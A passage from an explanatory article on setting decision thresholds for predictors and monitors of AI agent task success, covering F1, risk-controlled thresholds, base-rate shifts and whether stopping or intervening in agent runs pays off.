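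A floor on success precision limits the average failure rate of the accepted tasks, but individual tasks can be riskier. The 800 accepted tasks fail 2.5% of the time overall, but 300 of them fail 5% of the time. Using an average also makes the decision about one task depend on the others. If the team received another 1,000 very easy tasks, of which only one failed, it could also accept the 100 tasks at p = 0.80, though they would be as risky as before, and still meet the target with 41 failures in 1,900 accepted tasks.

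A floor on failure recall has a different weakness, because it ignores the number of reviews. A floor of 80% again gives a threshold of 0.9 and 200 reviews. A floor of 90% raises the threshold to 0.97, which flags 500 tasks and catches 95 failures. The team is then treating a missed failure as being as bad as 20 to 100 reviews, which the person who asked for 90% may not have intended.

With a budget of 100 reviews, the threshold is 0.7 and the team catches 60 failures. That budget is right if a missed failure is as bad as 2.5 to 5 reviews. The threshold produces 100 flags per 1,000 tasks on average, so a team that receives 100 tasks a day and can review 10 would still get more than 10 flags on about 42% of days. If the tasks can wait until the end of the day, the team can review the 10 with the lowest p.

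### The highest F1

Suppose the user has flagged n tasks and caught k of the M failures. Failure F1 is then 2k / (n + M). If the user flags one more task, whose chance of failure is q, the numerator rises by 2q on average and the denominator by 1. F1 therefore improves when

(2k + 2q) / (n + M + 1) > 2k / (n + M)

which simplifies to q > k / (n + M). The right-hand side is half the current F1, so the user should keep flagging until the next task's chance of failure is below half the F1 reached so far.

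In the running example, failure F1 peaks at 0.60, so the rule flags a task when its chance of failure exceeds 0.30, which means p is below 0.70. This flags the tasks at p = 0.60 and accepts those at p = 0.80.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this result for calibrated probabilities as a special case of a rule that holds for any score. The rule is to flag a task when the odds of failure at its score are at least TP / (TP + FP + FN), calculated at the best threshold. Gilbert proposed that ratio as an index for tornado forecasts in 1884. Here it is 60/140 = 0.43, and odds of 0.43 correspond to a probability of 0.30. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by calculus.

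Because F1 never exceeds 1, the cut is never above one half. A team that maximises failure F1 therefore treats a missed failure as at least as bad as 2 reviews. A team that maximises success F1, perhaps because its software uses success as the positive class, treats a missed failure as at most as bad as 2 reviews. In the example, success F1 peaks at 0.962, so the team accepts every task with p above 0.481 and misses 60 failures.

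| Rule | Threshold | Tasks flagged | Implied cost of a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success precision of at least 97.5% | 0.9 | 200 | 5 to 20 reviews |
| Failure recall of at least 80% | 0.9 | 200 | 5 to 20 reviews |
| Failure recall of at least 90% | 0.97 | 500 | 20 to 100 reviews |
| Budget of 100 reviews | 0.7 | 100 | 2.5 to 5 reviews |
| Highest failure F1 | 0.7 | 100 | 2.5 to 5 reviews |
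| Highest success F1 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.25 to 2.5 reviews |

The last column gives ranges because the example has only five values of p, so a range of costs leads to the same decisions.

Lipton and colleagues point out that the F1 threshold, unlike a cost-based one, depends on how well the classifier does on the whole batch. If the agent improves to a 97% success rate and both recalls stay the same at every threshold, the highest failure F1 falls to 0.455 and the F1 threshold moves from 0.30 to 0.23. The implied cost of a missed failure rises from 3.3 reviews to 4.4, although the real costs of a missed failure and a review have not changed.

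Maximising F1 also produces strange thresholds when a predictor is uninformative. If every task in the running example had p = 0.9, flagging every task would give the highest failure F1, 0.18. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they assigned 26,853 subject headings to medical articles and chose the threshold for each heading that maximised its F1. Their model had almost no information about some rare headings. For "Platypus", the chosen threshold was a probability of about 0.0002, and the system attached the heading to 980 articles.

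A threshold chosen by its F1 on past tasks doesn't need calibrated probabilities, unlike a cost-based threshold. The same is true of the other rules based on counts. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a score ranks tasks correctly, some threshold on it achieves the best F1. Squaring every p keeps the ranking the same, so the bug that does this would do no harm if the developer chose the threshold after the bug appeared.

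### Accuracy-rejection curves

A team that wants to limit errors can first check what share of tasks it would have to flag under different limits. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the share of accepted tasks that succeed against the share of all tasks that the user rejects, or in this case flags. In the running example, the curve rises from 0.90 with no tasks flagged to 0.99 with 50% flagged. The team finds where the curve first reaches the target success rate and reads off the share of tasks it would have to flag.

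*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turns this curve into a benchmark. Its "predictably valid region" is the share of tasks the user can accept at a given error tolerance. In the running example, this is 90% of tasks at a tolerance of 5%, 80% at 2.5% and 50% at 1%. Lowering the tolerance from 2.5% to 1% therefore requires another 300 reviews and prevents 15 failures.

Pacchiardi and colleagues score each language model together with its predictor. If they scored predictors alone, a model that always failed would do best, because its results are perfectly predictable. But under joint scoring, a good model can score well even with a useless predictor. Accepting everything satisfies a 10% tolerance in the running example. For a model that succeeds 97% of the time, it also satisfies a 5% tolerance, the strictest in the benchmark's main results.

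Those results cover 41 models from 2024 or earlier, each paired with 12 simple predictors that use only the text of the question. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the best model answered 75% of questions correctly, and only a few predictors had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs could accept many questions at a 20% tolerance but far fewer at 10%, and at tolerances below 5% the accepted share was close to zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance. Accepted shares were even lower when Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the predictors to a different benchmark without retraining them.

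### Separate data for each step

A developer who uses the same tasks to fit a predictor, choose its threshold and report its results will overstate how well it works. The safest procedure splits the past tasks into four parts:

1. Fit the predictor on the first part.
2. Recalibrate its probabilities on the second.
3. Choose the threshold on the third, using a rule written down in advance.
4. Test the predictor once on the fourth, with the threshold fixed, and report all four counts.

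With 5,000 past tasks and a success rate of 0.9, a developer could use 2,000 tasks for fitting and 1,000 for each of the other steps, with about 100 failures in each 1,000. All runs of the same task should go into the same part. Otherwise the predictor may do well on the test because the same tasks were in its training data.

A developer with few failures can usually skip either recalibration or setting aside data to choose the threshold. A developer who calculates the threshold from costs needs recalibrated probabilities but no data for choosing the threshold. One who chooses it to meet a review budget or a recall floor needs data for that choice, but recalibration wouldn't change which tasks are flagged. Separate data for both steps is necessary when the developer uses such a target and also gives the probabilities to other people.

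### How much the counts can vary

Catching 80 of 100 failures suggests a failure recall of 0.80, but another 100 failures would give a somewhat different figure. Wilson's interval for a share r of n cases is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Failures caught | Failure recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
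| 12 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

Ten failures are too few to rule out that the predictor misses half of all failures, and 15 would not help much. Success precision is also uncertain. If 20 of 800 accepted tasks fail, the estimate is 97.5%, but the interval runs from 96.2% to 98.4%, so a team that promised 97.5% may be delivering 96.2%.

These intervals assume that the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the data. If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best, its measured performance is probably partly luck. For example, a threshold that accepts 800 of the validation tasks and has a true success precision of 97.0% will appear to meet a 97.5% floor almost one time in four. A developer who wants as few flags as possible will pick the loosest threshold that passes, and so will tend to pick one that passed by luck.

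Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that F1 is especially prone to it. If an uninformative predictor ranks 1,000 validation tasks, of which 10 fail, flagging every task gives the highest expected F1 for failures, about 0.02. But if the top-ranked task happens to be a failure, flagging only that task gives an F1 of 0.18, and the developer will choose a threshold that flags almost nothing. They calculate that the chance of this happening does not shrink until the validation set reaches about 10,000 tasks.

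### An error limit that holds with high probability

*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, apply it to yes-or-no decisions. The user states a limit α on the share of accepted tasks that fail, and a small risk δ of exceeding that limit. The method then works as follows:

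1. Before looking at the validation outcomes, list the candidate thresholds from the strictest (most flags) to the loosest.
2. At the first threshold, count the accepted tasks, N, and the failures among them, K.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing K or fewer failures in N tasks if the true failure rate were exactly α. This is a sum of binomial probabilities.
4. If that chance is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop, and use the loosest certified threshold.

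If the first threshold fails the test, the user has no certified threshold and flags everything. The fixed order makes repeated testing safe. To certify any threshold that exceeds the limit, the method must first certify the earliest such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The table applies the method to the running example with δ = 0.10, treating the 1,000 tasks as validation data.

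| Accepted | Failures | Observed failure rate | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | below 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | below 0.001 | 0.56 |
| 900 | 40 | 4.4% | 0.25 | not tested |

For a limit of 5%, the method accepts 800 tasks, while a developer who looked only at the observed rate would accept 900. The observed success rate among the 800 is 97.5%. To guarantee that rate, the limit must be 2.5%, and the method then accepts only 500 tasks, which leaves 300 more to review. The lowest limit this sample can support for the 800 tasks is about 3.4%.

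Strict limits need a lot of data. Even with no failures among the accepted tasks, N must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). With δ = 0.10, that is 45 tasks for a limit of 5%, 230 for 1% and 2,302 for 0.1%.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three rules for choosing a threshold, using models that output a probability for decisions such as whether to block a prompt. One, the naive rule, uses the probabilities as they are, so for a limit of 5% it accepts every case with an error probability below 5%. Another, the empirical rule, picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit on validation data. The comparison covered 47 pairs of a model and a dataset at six limits from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

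| Rule | Settings with a test result | Over the limit on test data | Mean excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule's 51.7% is about what one would expect, because the rule chooses thresholds right at the limit and the test result then exceeds it by chance about half the time, usually by little. The naive rule's errors are much larger because some models' probabilities were badly wrong. The naive rule can also be too cautious. At a limit of 15%, one well-ranked model let through only 69% of harmless prompts under the naive rule, compared with 97% under Learn Then Test.

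The 7.8% looks better than it should, because the method certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, and those were presumably the harder ones. At a limit of 5%, it certified a threshold in only 10 of 47 settings. A better classifier makes certification more likely. At a limit of 15%, one small model had a certified threshold on one of the six datasets before fine-tuning and on all six afterwards. The cases that the limit was meant to keep out made up 44% to 67% of the test data, so the results are weak evidence of how often a team could certify a threshold when failures are rare.

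The guarantee requires that the live tasks come from the same distribution as the validation tasks. *LEC* (2025) provides a weaker guarantee under a similar assumption. It keeps the error rate below the limit on average over possible validation sets, so the error rate at the threshold chosen from any one set may still exceed the limit.

### When the base rate changes

If the share of successes changes after the developer has chosen a threshold, the developer can adjust the predictions with the same odds correction that undoes rebalancing, multiplying the predicted odds of success by the odds of the new base rate and dividing by the odds of the old one. This correction assumes that the distribution of scores has stayed the same among successes and among failures.

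Suppose the failure rate in the running example rises to 50%, and the team keeps its threshold of 0.9 on the old scores. The predictor still flags 80% of failures and 13.3% of successes. Of 1,000 tasks, it now flags 400 failures and 67 successes, so failure precision rises from 0.40 to 0.86, and anyone who tracked only failure precision would think the system had improved. But success precision falls from 0.975 to 0.81, because 100 of the 533 accepted tasks fail.

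The rules respond to the change in different ways if the team reapplies them:

| Rule | Flagged when 10% fail | Flagged when 50% fail | Failures caught when 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success precision of at least 97.5% | 200 | 1,000 | 500 of 500 |
| Failure recall of at least 80% | 200 | 467 | 400 of 500 |
| Budget of 100 reviews | 100 | 100 | 97 of 500 |
| Highest failure F1 | 100 | 467 | 400 of 500 |

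The team now has to flag everything under the precision floor, because even the safest group succeeds only 91.7% of the time. A cost-based threshold does not change if the team applies it to the corrected probabilities.

The team can estimate the new base rate by checking a random sample of live tasks. If only the mix has changed, it can also use the share of tasks the predictor accepts, S for success recall and F for failure recall:

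new base rate = (accepted share − (1 − F)) / (S + F − 1)

When the accepted share falls from 0.80 to 0.533, the formula gives (0.533 − 0.20) / 0.667 = 0.5.

The assumption behind the correction is often doubtful for AI agents. EconoTimes reported success rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code. If a predictor calibrated on monitoring is applied to writing serving code, the correction divides the odds by 11.3, so a p of 0.90 becomes 0.44. But a failure to notice a problem in a training run probably looks quite different from a failure to write working code. The team would do better to collect outcomes on the new work and refit the predictor.

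The correction can also make the probabilities less accurate. If the predictor already recognises both kinds of work and gives each the right probabilities, the average p falls without correction when the share of serving code rises. Correcting the odds would then count the same change twice.

Base rates also change over time. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. If only the mix of outcomes had changed, a predicted success probability of 0.50 in March would correspond to 0.74 in October. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the new tasks may not resemble the old ones.

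### Transfer to a new agent

A new agent can differ from earlier ones in both its success rate and the ways it fails. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests how well calibration holds up under these differences, using 4,989 runs by 10 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Like EarlyEval, the system estimates the chances of success and failure during a run and stops the run when either estimate reaches 0.95. For each agent, Cao trained the predictor on runs by the other nine.

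On average, the success predictions transferred well. The system stopped 2,465 runs as likely successes with a mean confidence of 96.6%, and 94.6% of them succeeded. But at the same threshold, success precision ranged from 0.783 for GPT-5 mini to 1.00 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro figure means little because all of that model's runs in the test data succeeded, so a prediction of success could not be wrong. The GPT-5 mini figure is based on 235 stopped runs and is too low to be explained by chance.

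Cao then applied the odds correction using each agent's true success rate, which nobody would know in advance for a new agent. For GPT-5 mini, the gap between confidence and actual success fell only from 0.186 to 0.142. For predictions of failure, the average gap across all agents fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but nearly all of that drop comes from 25 Gemini 3 Pro runs that the system had wrongly stopped as failures. Without those runs, the average gap was already about 0.042 before the correction.

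To check whether retraining caused the differences, Cao left out two agents at a time and scored both with one predictor. The two agents' gaps typically differed by only 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions. The predictors were overconfident about GPT-5 mini's successes and Claude Opus 4.6's failures, whichever other agent Cao left out. Raising the threshold did not fix the error for GPT-5 mini, whose gap after the odds correction was 0.11 at a threshold of 0.90 and 0.17 at 0.975.

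The audit does not explain these errors, and Cao could not confirm them on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, which consists of tasks in a computer terminal. Cao trained new predictors for it and kept the threshold at 0.95. The system never stopped a GPT-5 mini run as a likely success, and it stopped too few Claude Opus 4.6 runs as failures to measure the gap well. It reached a decision on 24% of all TerminalBench runs, compared with 57% on SWE-bench Verified, so the same threshold saved much less computation.

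Cao recommends checking the predictor's decisions on each new agent before relying on them. A small check can reveal an error as large as the one for GPT-5 mini. If a team let 30 of that agent's predicted successes run to the end, six or seven would fail on average, while the predictor's confidence implies about one failure.

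## Do good scores lead to good decisions about AI agents?

The cost calculations so far assume that a review always repairs a failure and never damages a success. That is reasonable when a person checks finished work. But many teams want to intervene while the agent is still working, by warning it, making it retry or stopping it. These interventions can ruin a run that would have succeeded, and a score computed from past predictions doesn't measure that harm.

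### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and estimates the chance that the run will fail. On 1,372 held-out steps, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.96. They then used it in live runs, where the system intervened up to three times per run when the estimated chance of failure exceeded 0.6. It either undid the agent's last action and made the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

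The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved in the best of four versions, which used one of the two actions with or without temperature scaling of the critic's probabilities. HotPotQA consists of questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with critic | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
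| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

The effect on HotPotQA ranged from no change to a loss of 26 points. The largest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, every version lowered success for all three models.

The critic raised far more false alarms in live runs than its F1 suggests. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA tasks with Qwen-3-8B, it intervened at least three times on 78 tasks. The agent had solved 58 of the 100 on its own, so at least 36 of those 78 were tasks it could solve without help. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run with ten checks has about a 40% chance of at least one.

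Some agents recovered badly after the critic interrupted them. One immediately identified the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, but after the critic intervened, it started searching and ran out of steps before answering. MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer in 46% of its HotPotQA runs with the critic, compared with 3% without it.

Even with perfect predictions, intervening only on the HotPotQA runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points. For Qwen-3-8B, intervening at random steps as often as the critic did gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold.

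### How common failures must be

Let f be the agent's failure rate without the critic. Suppose that interventions turn a share r of the failures into successes (the recovery rate) and a share d of the successes into failures (the disruption rate). The change in the success rate is then

f × r − (1 − f) × d

which is positive when f > d/(r + d). If the agent fails 10% of the time, this means 0.1r > 0.9d, so the recovery rate must be more than nine times the disruption rate.

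In the HotPotQA pass described above, 7 of 42 failures became successes and 11 of 58 successes became failures. That gives r = 0.17, d = 0.19 and a break-even failure rate of 0.53. The actual failure rate was lower, at 0.42, so the success rate fell from 58% to 54%. At the same rates, the running example would turn about 17 of its 100 failures into successes and about 171 of its 900 successes into failures, cutting the success rate from 90% to about 75%.

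Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring both rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their 50-task ALFWorld pilot, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the tasks. With r at about 0.12 and d at about 0.56, the break-even failure rate was 82%, below the observed rate, so the formula predicted a gain. The full test showed a gain, but the pilot's disruption rate was based on only about five solved tasks in each pass.

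The formula always matches the observed change on the tasks used to measure r and d, so it makes a real prediction only for new tasks. The match is also useful for checking published figures. For GLM-4.7, the paper's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain. But no version of the critic raised that model's success rate on either benchmark, so the counts and the success rates can't come from the same set of runs.

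A pilot should also include a second run without the critic, because an agent can get different results on the same task. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, picking the better of two ordinary runs would raise success from 57% to 68%. Rerunning the agent therefore rescues about 11 tasks in 100 and spoils about as many. This variation inflates both r and d, although it cancels out on average in the net change.

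The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single run. If an intervention has a chance u of rescuing a failing run and a chance v of derailing a good one, it helps on average when

(1 − p) × u > p × v, or equivalently 1 − p > v/(u + v)

An agent that is easily derailed needs a much higher trigger than one that takes corrections well, so a fixed 0.6 can't suit both.

Recalibration also changes when the critic intervenes, if the developer keeps the same threshold. Vasudev and colleagues fitted a temperature of 8.8 for GLM-4.7, so the critic's original failure estimate had to exceed 0.97, rather than 0.6, before it intervened. Interventions fell by 71%. On ALFWorld, the version without temperature scaling did better in five of six comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Vasudev and colleagues say that temperatures fitted on question answering suppressed useful interventions on household tasks. This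 is plausible, but they also report fitting the temperature on ALFWorld data, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

The critic's AUROC of 0.94 was also measured on held-out steps from only 21 tasks. A critic can get a high AUROC by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that attempted two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easy task a 0.9 chance of success and every run of the hard task a 0.1 chance. There are 100 ways to pair a successful run with a failed one. The predictor ranks 81 of these pairs correctly and 1 wrongly, and the other 18 are ties because both runs are of the same task. Its AUROC is 0.90,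 but it can't help anyone decide which run to stop.

Pooled AUROC compares all successes with all failures. Within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same agent. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same agent and task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC across the other pairs

In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.0007, so ranking every same-task pair perfectly instead of randomly would add less than 0.0004 to pooled AUROC through those pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of reasoning models, points out that w is zero when there is one attempt per task. The agent in the running example attempts each task once, so its AUROC of 0.894 measures only how well the predictor ranks different tasks.

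To test how well task difficulty alone predicts success, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same agent failed the same task. On 80,036 coding runs by Llama-3 models, its pooled AUROC was 0.945 and its within-task AUROC was 0.5.

Log loss and the Brier score have the same limitation when an evaluator pools tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared three predictors on LiveClawBench, which covers 17 models and ten kinds of work. The last row of the table adds a forecast that always equals the overall success rate.

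| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other runs of the same task by the same agent | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 |
| The run itself | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.340 |
| None (constant forecast) | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.680 |

The task's record gives a much better forecast than the run does. Adding the whole run to that record barely improves log loss and leaves the Brier score unchanged to three decimals. A team choosing by any of these scores would prefer the predictor in the top row to the one that uses the run. But only the predictor that uses the run can distinguish between two attempts at the same task, and even with the whole run, its within-task AUROC was just 0.587.

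The within-task signal is even weaker early in a run. The monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Predictors based on the agent's internal activations averaged about 0.51 on two open models, so the early predictions that Ruan and colleagues made from activations may partly reflect task difficulty.

Failures of stronger agents were also harder to spot. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern is discouraging for monitoring agents that rarely fail.

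### Does stopping runs pay?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks each policy solved. One policy chose the next task by its estimated chance of success per token, starting from another model's results on the same tasks. With 2 million tokens, it solved 162 tasks. Working through the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy given every task's success rate solved 173. Part of the advantage over working in turn comes from using each task's average token use, which the researchers took from the full records.

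In a test on 250 tasks, stopping runs that looked likely to fail solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, depending on the budget. Combining the two policies was no better than choosing tasks well on its own. In simulations of monitors of different quality, stopping became worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and about 0.84 with 10 million.

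These thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues caution that they replayed old runs rather than intervening in live ones, and that most of their data come from coding. Their allocation results apply best when a team has earlier attempts at the same tasks or results from a similar model.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, reached a similar conclusion from 147,002 coding runs, although the two studies share an author and a dataset. They stopped low-scoring runs after 20,000 tokens and restarted them from scratch, with a limit of 75,000 tokens for both attempts. For one agent, this solved 20.7% of tasks, compared with 18.7% when they stopped the same number of runs at random and 28.7% when they let every run continue. Most of the gain over random stopping came from stopping runs on harder tasks, which were less likely to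 succeed anyway. Across all settings, continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens than either kind of restart in 216 of 224 comparisons.

The strongest evidence for stopping comes from *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor, a set of small language models, periodically checks the agent's last three steps and had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Even so, it lowered the cost per solved task for GPT-5.6 Luna by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified and by 24% to 31% on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 5, monitoring Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, had the best AUROC in the study (0.747) but raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

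The difference is mostly the price of monitoring. Let g be the share of running costs that stopping saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and k the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Then

new cost per solved task / old cost per solved task = (1 − g + m) / (1 − k)

so stopping lowers the cost per solved task only when g > m + k. Claude Opus 5 saved 16% of running costs, but its checks cost 45%, and it stopped 4.3% of the successful runs. This gives 1.29 / 0.957 = 1.35.

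A monitor that lowers the cost per solved task can still be a bad bargain. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna's runs cost $28.44 and solved 306 tasks. By Liang and colleagues' figures, their monitor saved about $1.55 but lost three of those solutions, a saving of about 50 cents per lost solution, which few teams would accept. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor lost 40 of the same agent's 144 solutions.

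That loss also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to how a fixed threshold will perform. The monitor's AUROC on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs was almost the same on both benchmarks (0.622 and 0.614), but the same threshold stopped 27.8% of successful runs on SWE-bench Pro and 1.0% on the other. Successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro, so the monitor had more chances to stop them by mistake.

Since each agent attempted each task once, the savings may also come largely from giving up on hard tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a team that can recognise those tasks beforehand can skip them instead of starting a run and stopping it early. Any monitor should therefore have to outperform a difficulty estimate made before the run.

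The benefit of stopping an attempt also depends on what the agent does next. In one test of *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to only 66.8%, but letting the new attempt reuse the old one's edits raised it to 71.8%.

Stopping runs early saves less when failures are rare. In *BAGEN*, stopping a run when the model itself judged success infeasible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If an agent fails 10% of the time and all its runs use the same number of tokens, even a 64% saving on failed runs is only about 6% of all tokens used.

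### Scoring forecasts made throughout a run

A monitor makes many forecasts during a run, and users may act on any of them. Scoring only the last forecast ignores the earlier ones, while scoring the average of all the forecasts can reward false reports. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at one step and 0.7 at the next. Two honest forecasts average 0.6, so a monitor scored on its average would get a better expected score by reporting 0.9 at the second step, which raises the average to 0.7.

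Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, solve this problem by scoring every forecast against the final outcome. Their Trajectory Proper Score is

TPS = Σ wₜ × S(pₜ, outcome)

where pₜ is the predicted chance of eventual success at step t, S is a strictly proper score such as the negative of log loss, and the weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. Because S is strictly proper, the expected total is best only when every forecast is the true chance of success given the run so far.

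By default, earlier forecasts get more weight because there is more time to act on them. In a three-step run, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the forecast probabilities of success are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the run fails, the log losses are 2.30, 0.92 and 0.22, and the TPS is −1.49. Scoring only the last forecast would give −0.22, which doesn't reflect the early overconfidence.

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 201 customer-service runs in which the agent nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibration with Platt scaling improved the TPS by 5.67 nats but changed the AUROC by only 0.01. The size of the TPS improvement depends on how the software clips the forecasts of 1.00. After recalibration, the forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than a constant forecast, so the agent's confidence contained almost no useful information.

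Runs that hit a step limit have no final outcome to score. In an online shopping test, 145 of 308 runs hit the limit, so scoring only the finished runs would leave out nearly half of all runs. Raghu and colleagues count the unfinished runs as failures, which they call a pessimistic approximation. Their theory covers limits fixed in advance but not a monitor that stops runs because they look bad. To learn how many of the flagged runs would have succeeded, a team using such a monitor needs to let a random sample of them finish.

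TPS doesn't separate task difficulty from the progress of a run, so a forecast that always equals the task's usual success rate can still score well. The tests also used only one model with one set of tools.

The step number can inflate scores too. On ALFWorld, failed runs tend to be longer, so most late steps belong to failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compares an agent's stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the step number and rates failure as more likely at later steps.

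| Steps compared | Agent's confidence (AUROC) | Step number only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| First three steps | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| All steps, within the same task | 0.651 | 0.750 |

The baseline performs best over whole runs, even when comparing runs of the same task, but it is no better than guessing in the first three steps, when stopping a run would save the most. An evaluation should therefore compare runs at the same step.

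The paper also describes training the agent to give better forecasts. Training raised pooled AUROC over the first three steps to between 0.74 and 0.79, but within-task AUROC did not clearly change. The agent had learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. Its Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to about 0.05, but a constant forecast would also score about 0.05. In a second text-based game, within-task AUROC did improve slightly over the first three steps.

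### Which score fits which decision?

**Allocating effort.** A team deciding which tasks to attempt or which model to use needs to know how difficulty varies, so pooled scores on new tasks are appropriate. But ranking tasks by their chance of success isn't enough. A task with a 0.9 chance of success that costs $3 yields 0.30 expected successes per dollar, while one with a 0.4 chance that costs $1 yields 0.40. The bug that squares every p would keep their order but make the $3 task appear to yield more per dollar. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) finds that AUROC can stay high even when estimates of task difficulty are poor. Log loss or the Brier score, compared with a constant forecast on the same tasks, is a better guide, but the most direct test is how many tasks the team solves within its budget.

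**Reviewing a result.** A review can't derail a finished run, and reviewers choose between results from different tasks, so pooled comparisons make sense here too. The best measure is the number of failures caught within the review budget, or the total cost if the team knows its costs. Reviews are not perfect, however. If reviewers in the running example repaired only 80% of the failures they saw, and a missed failure cost as much as 12 reviews, reviewing 200 tasks would still be the best policy, but the total cost would rise from 440 to 632.

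When choosing between two finished attempts at the same task, the task's difficulty is the same for both, so the classifier needs a good within-task AUROC at the end of the run.

Within-task AUROC at a fixed early step is a useful first screen for a monitor that decides which runs to interrupt. A monitor that scores 0.5 is no better than chance at picking which attempts at a task to stop, even if its pooled AUROC, log loss or calibration is good. A higher score justifies a live trial, in which the team compares using the monitor with letting every run finish and counts the solutions gained and lost as well as the money saved.

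Such a trial needs many tasks when failures are rare. Suppose an intervention turned 20 of the 100 failures in the running example into successes, but also turned 18 of the 900 successes into failures. The net gain would be 2 successes, with a 95% margin of error of about 12, so even 1,000 tasks would not be enough to tell whether the intervention helped.
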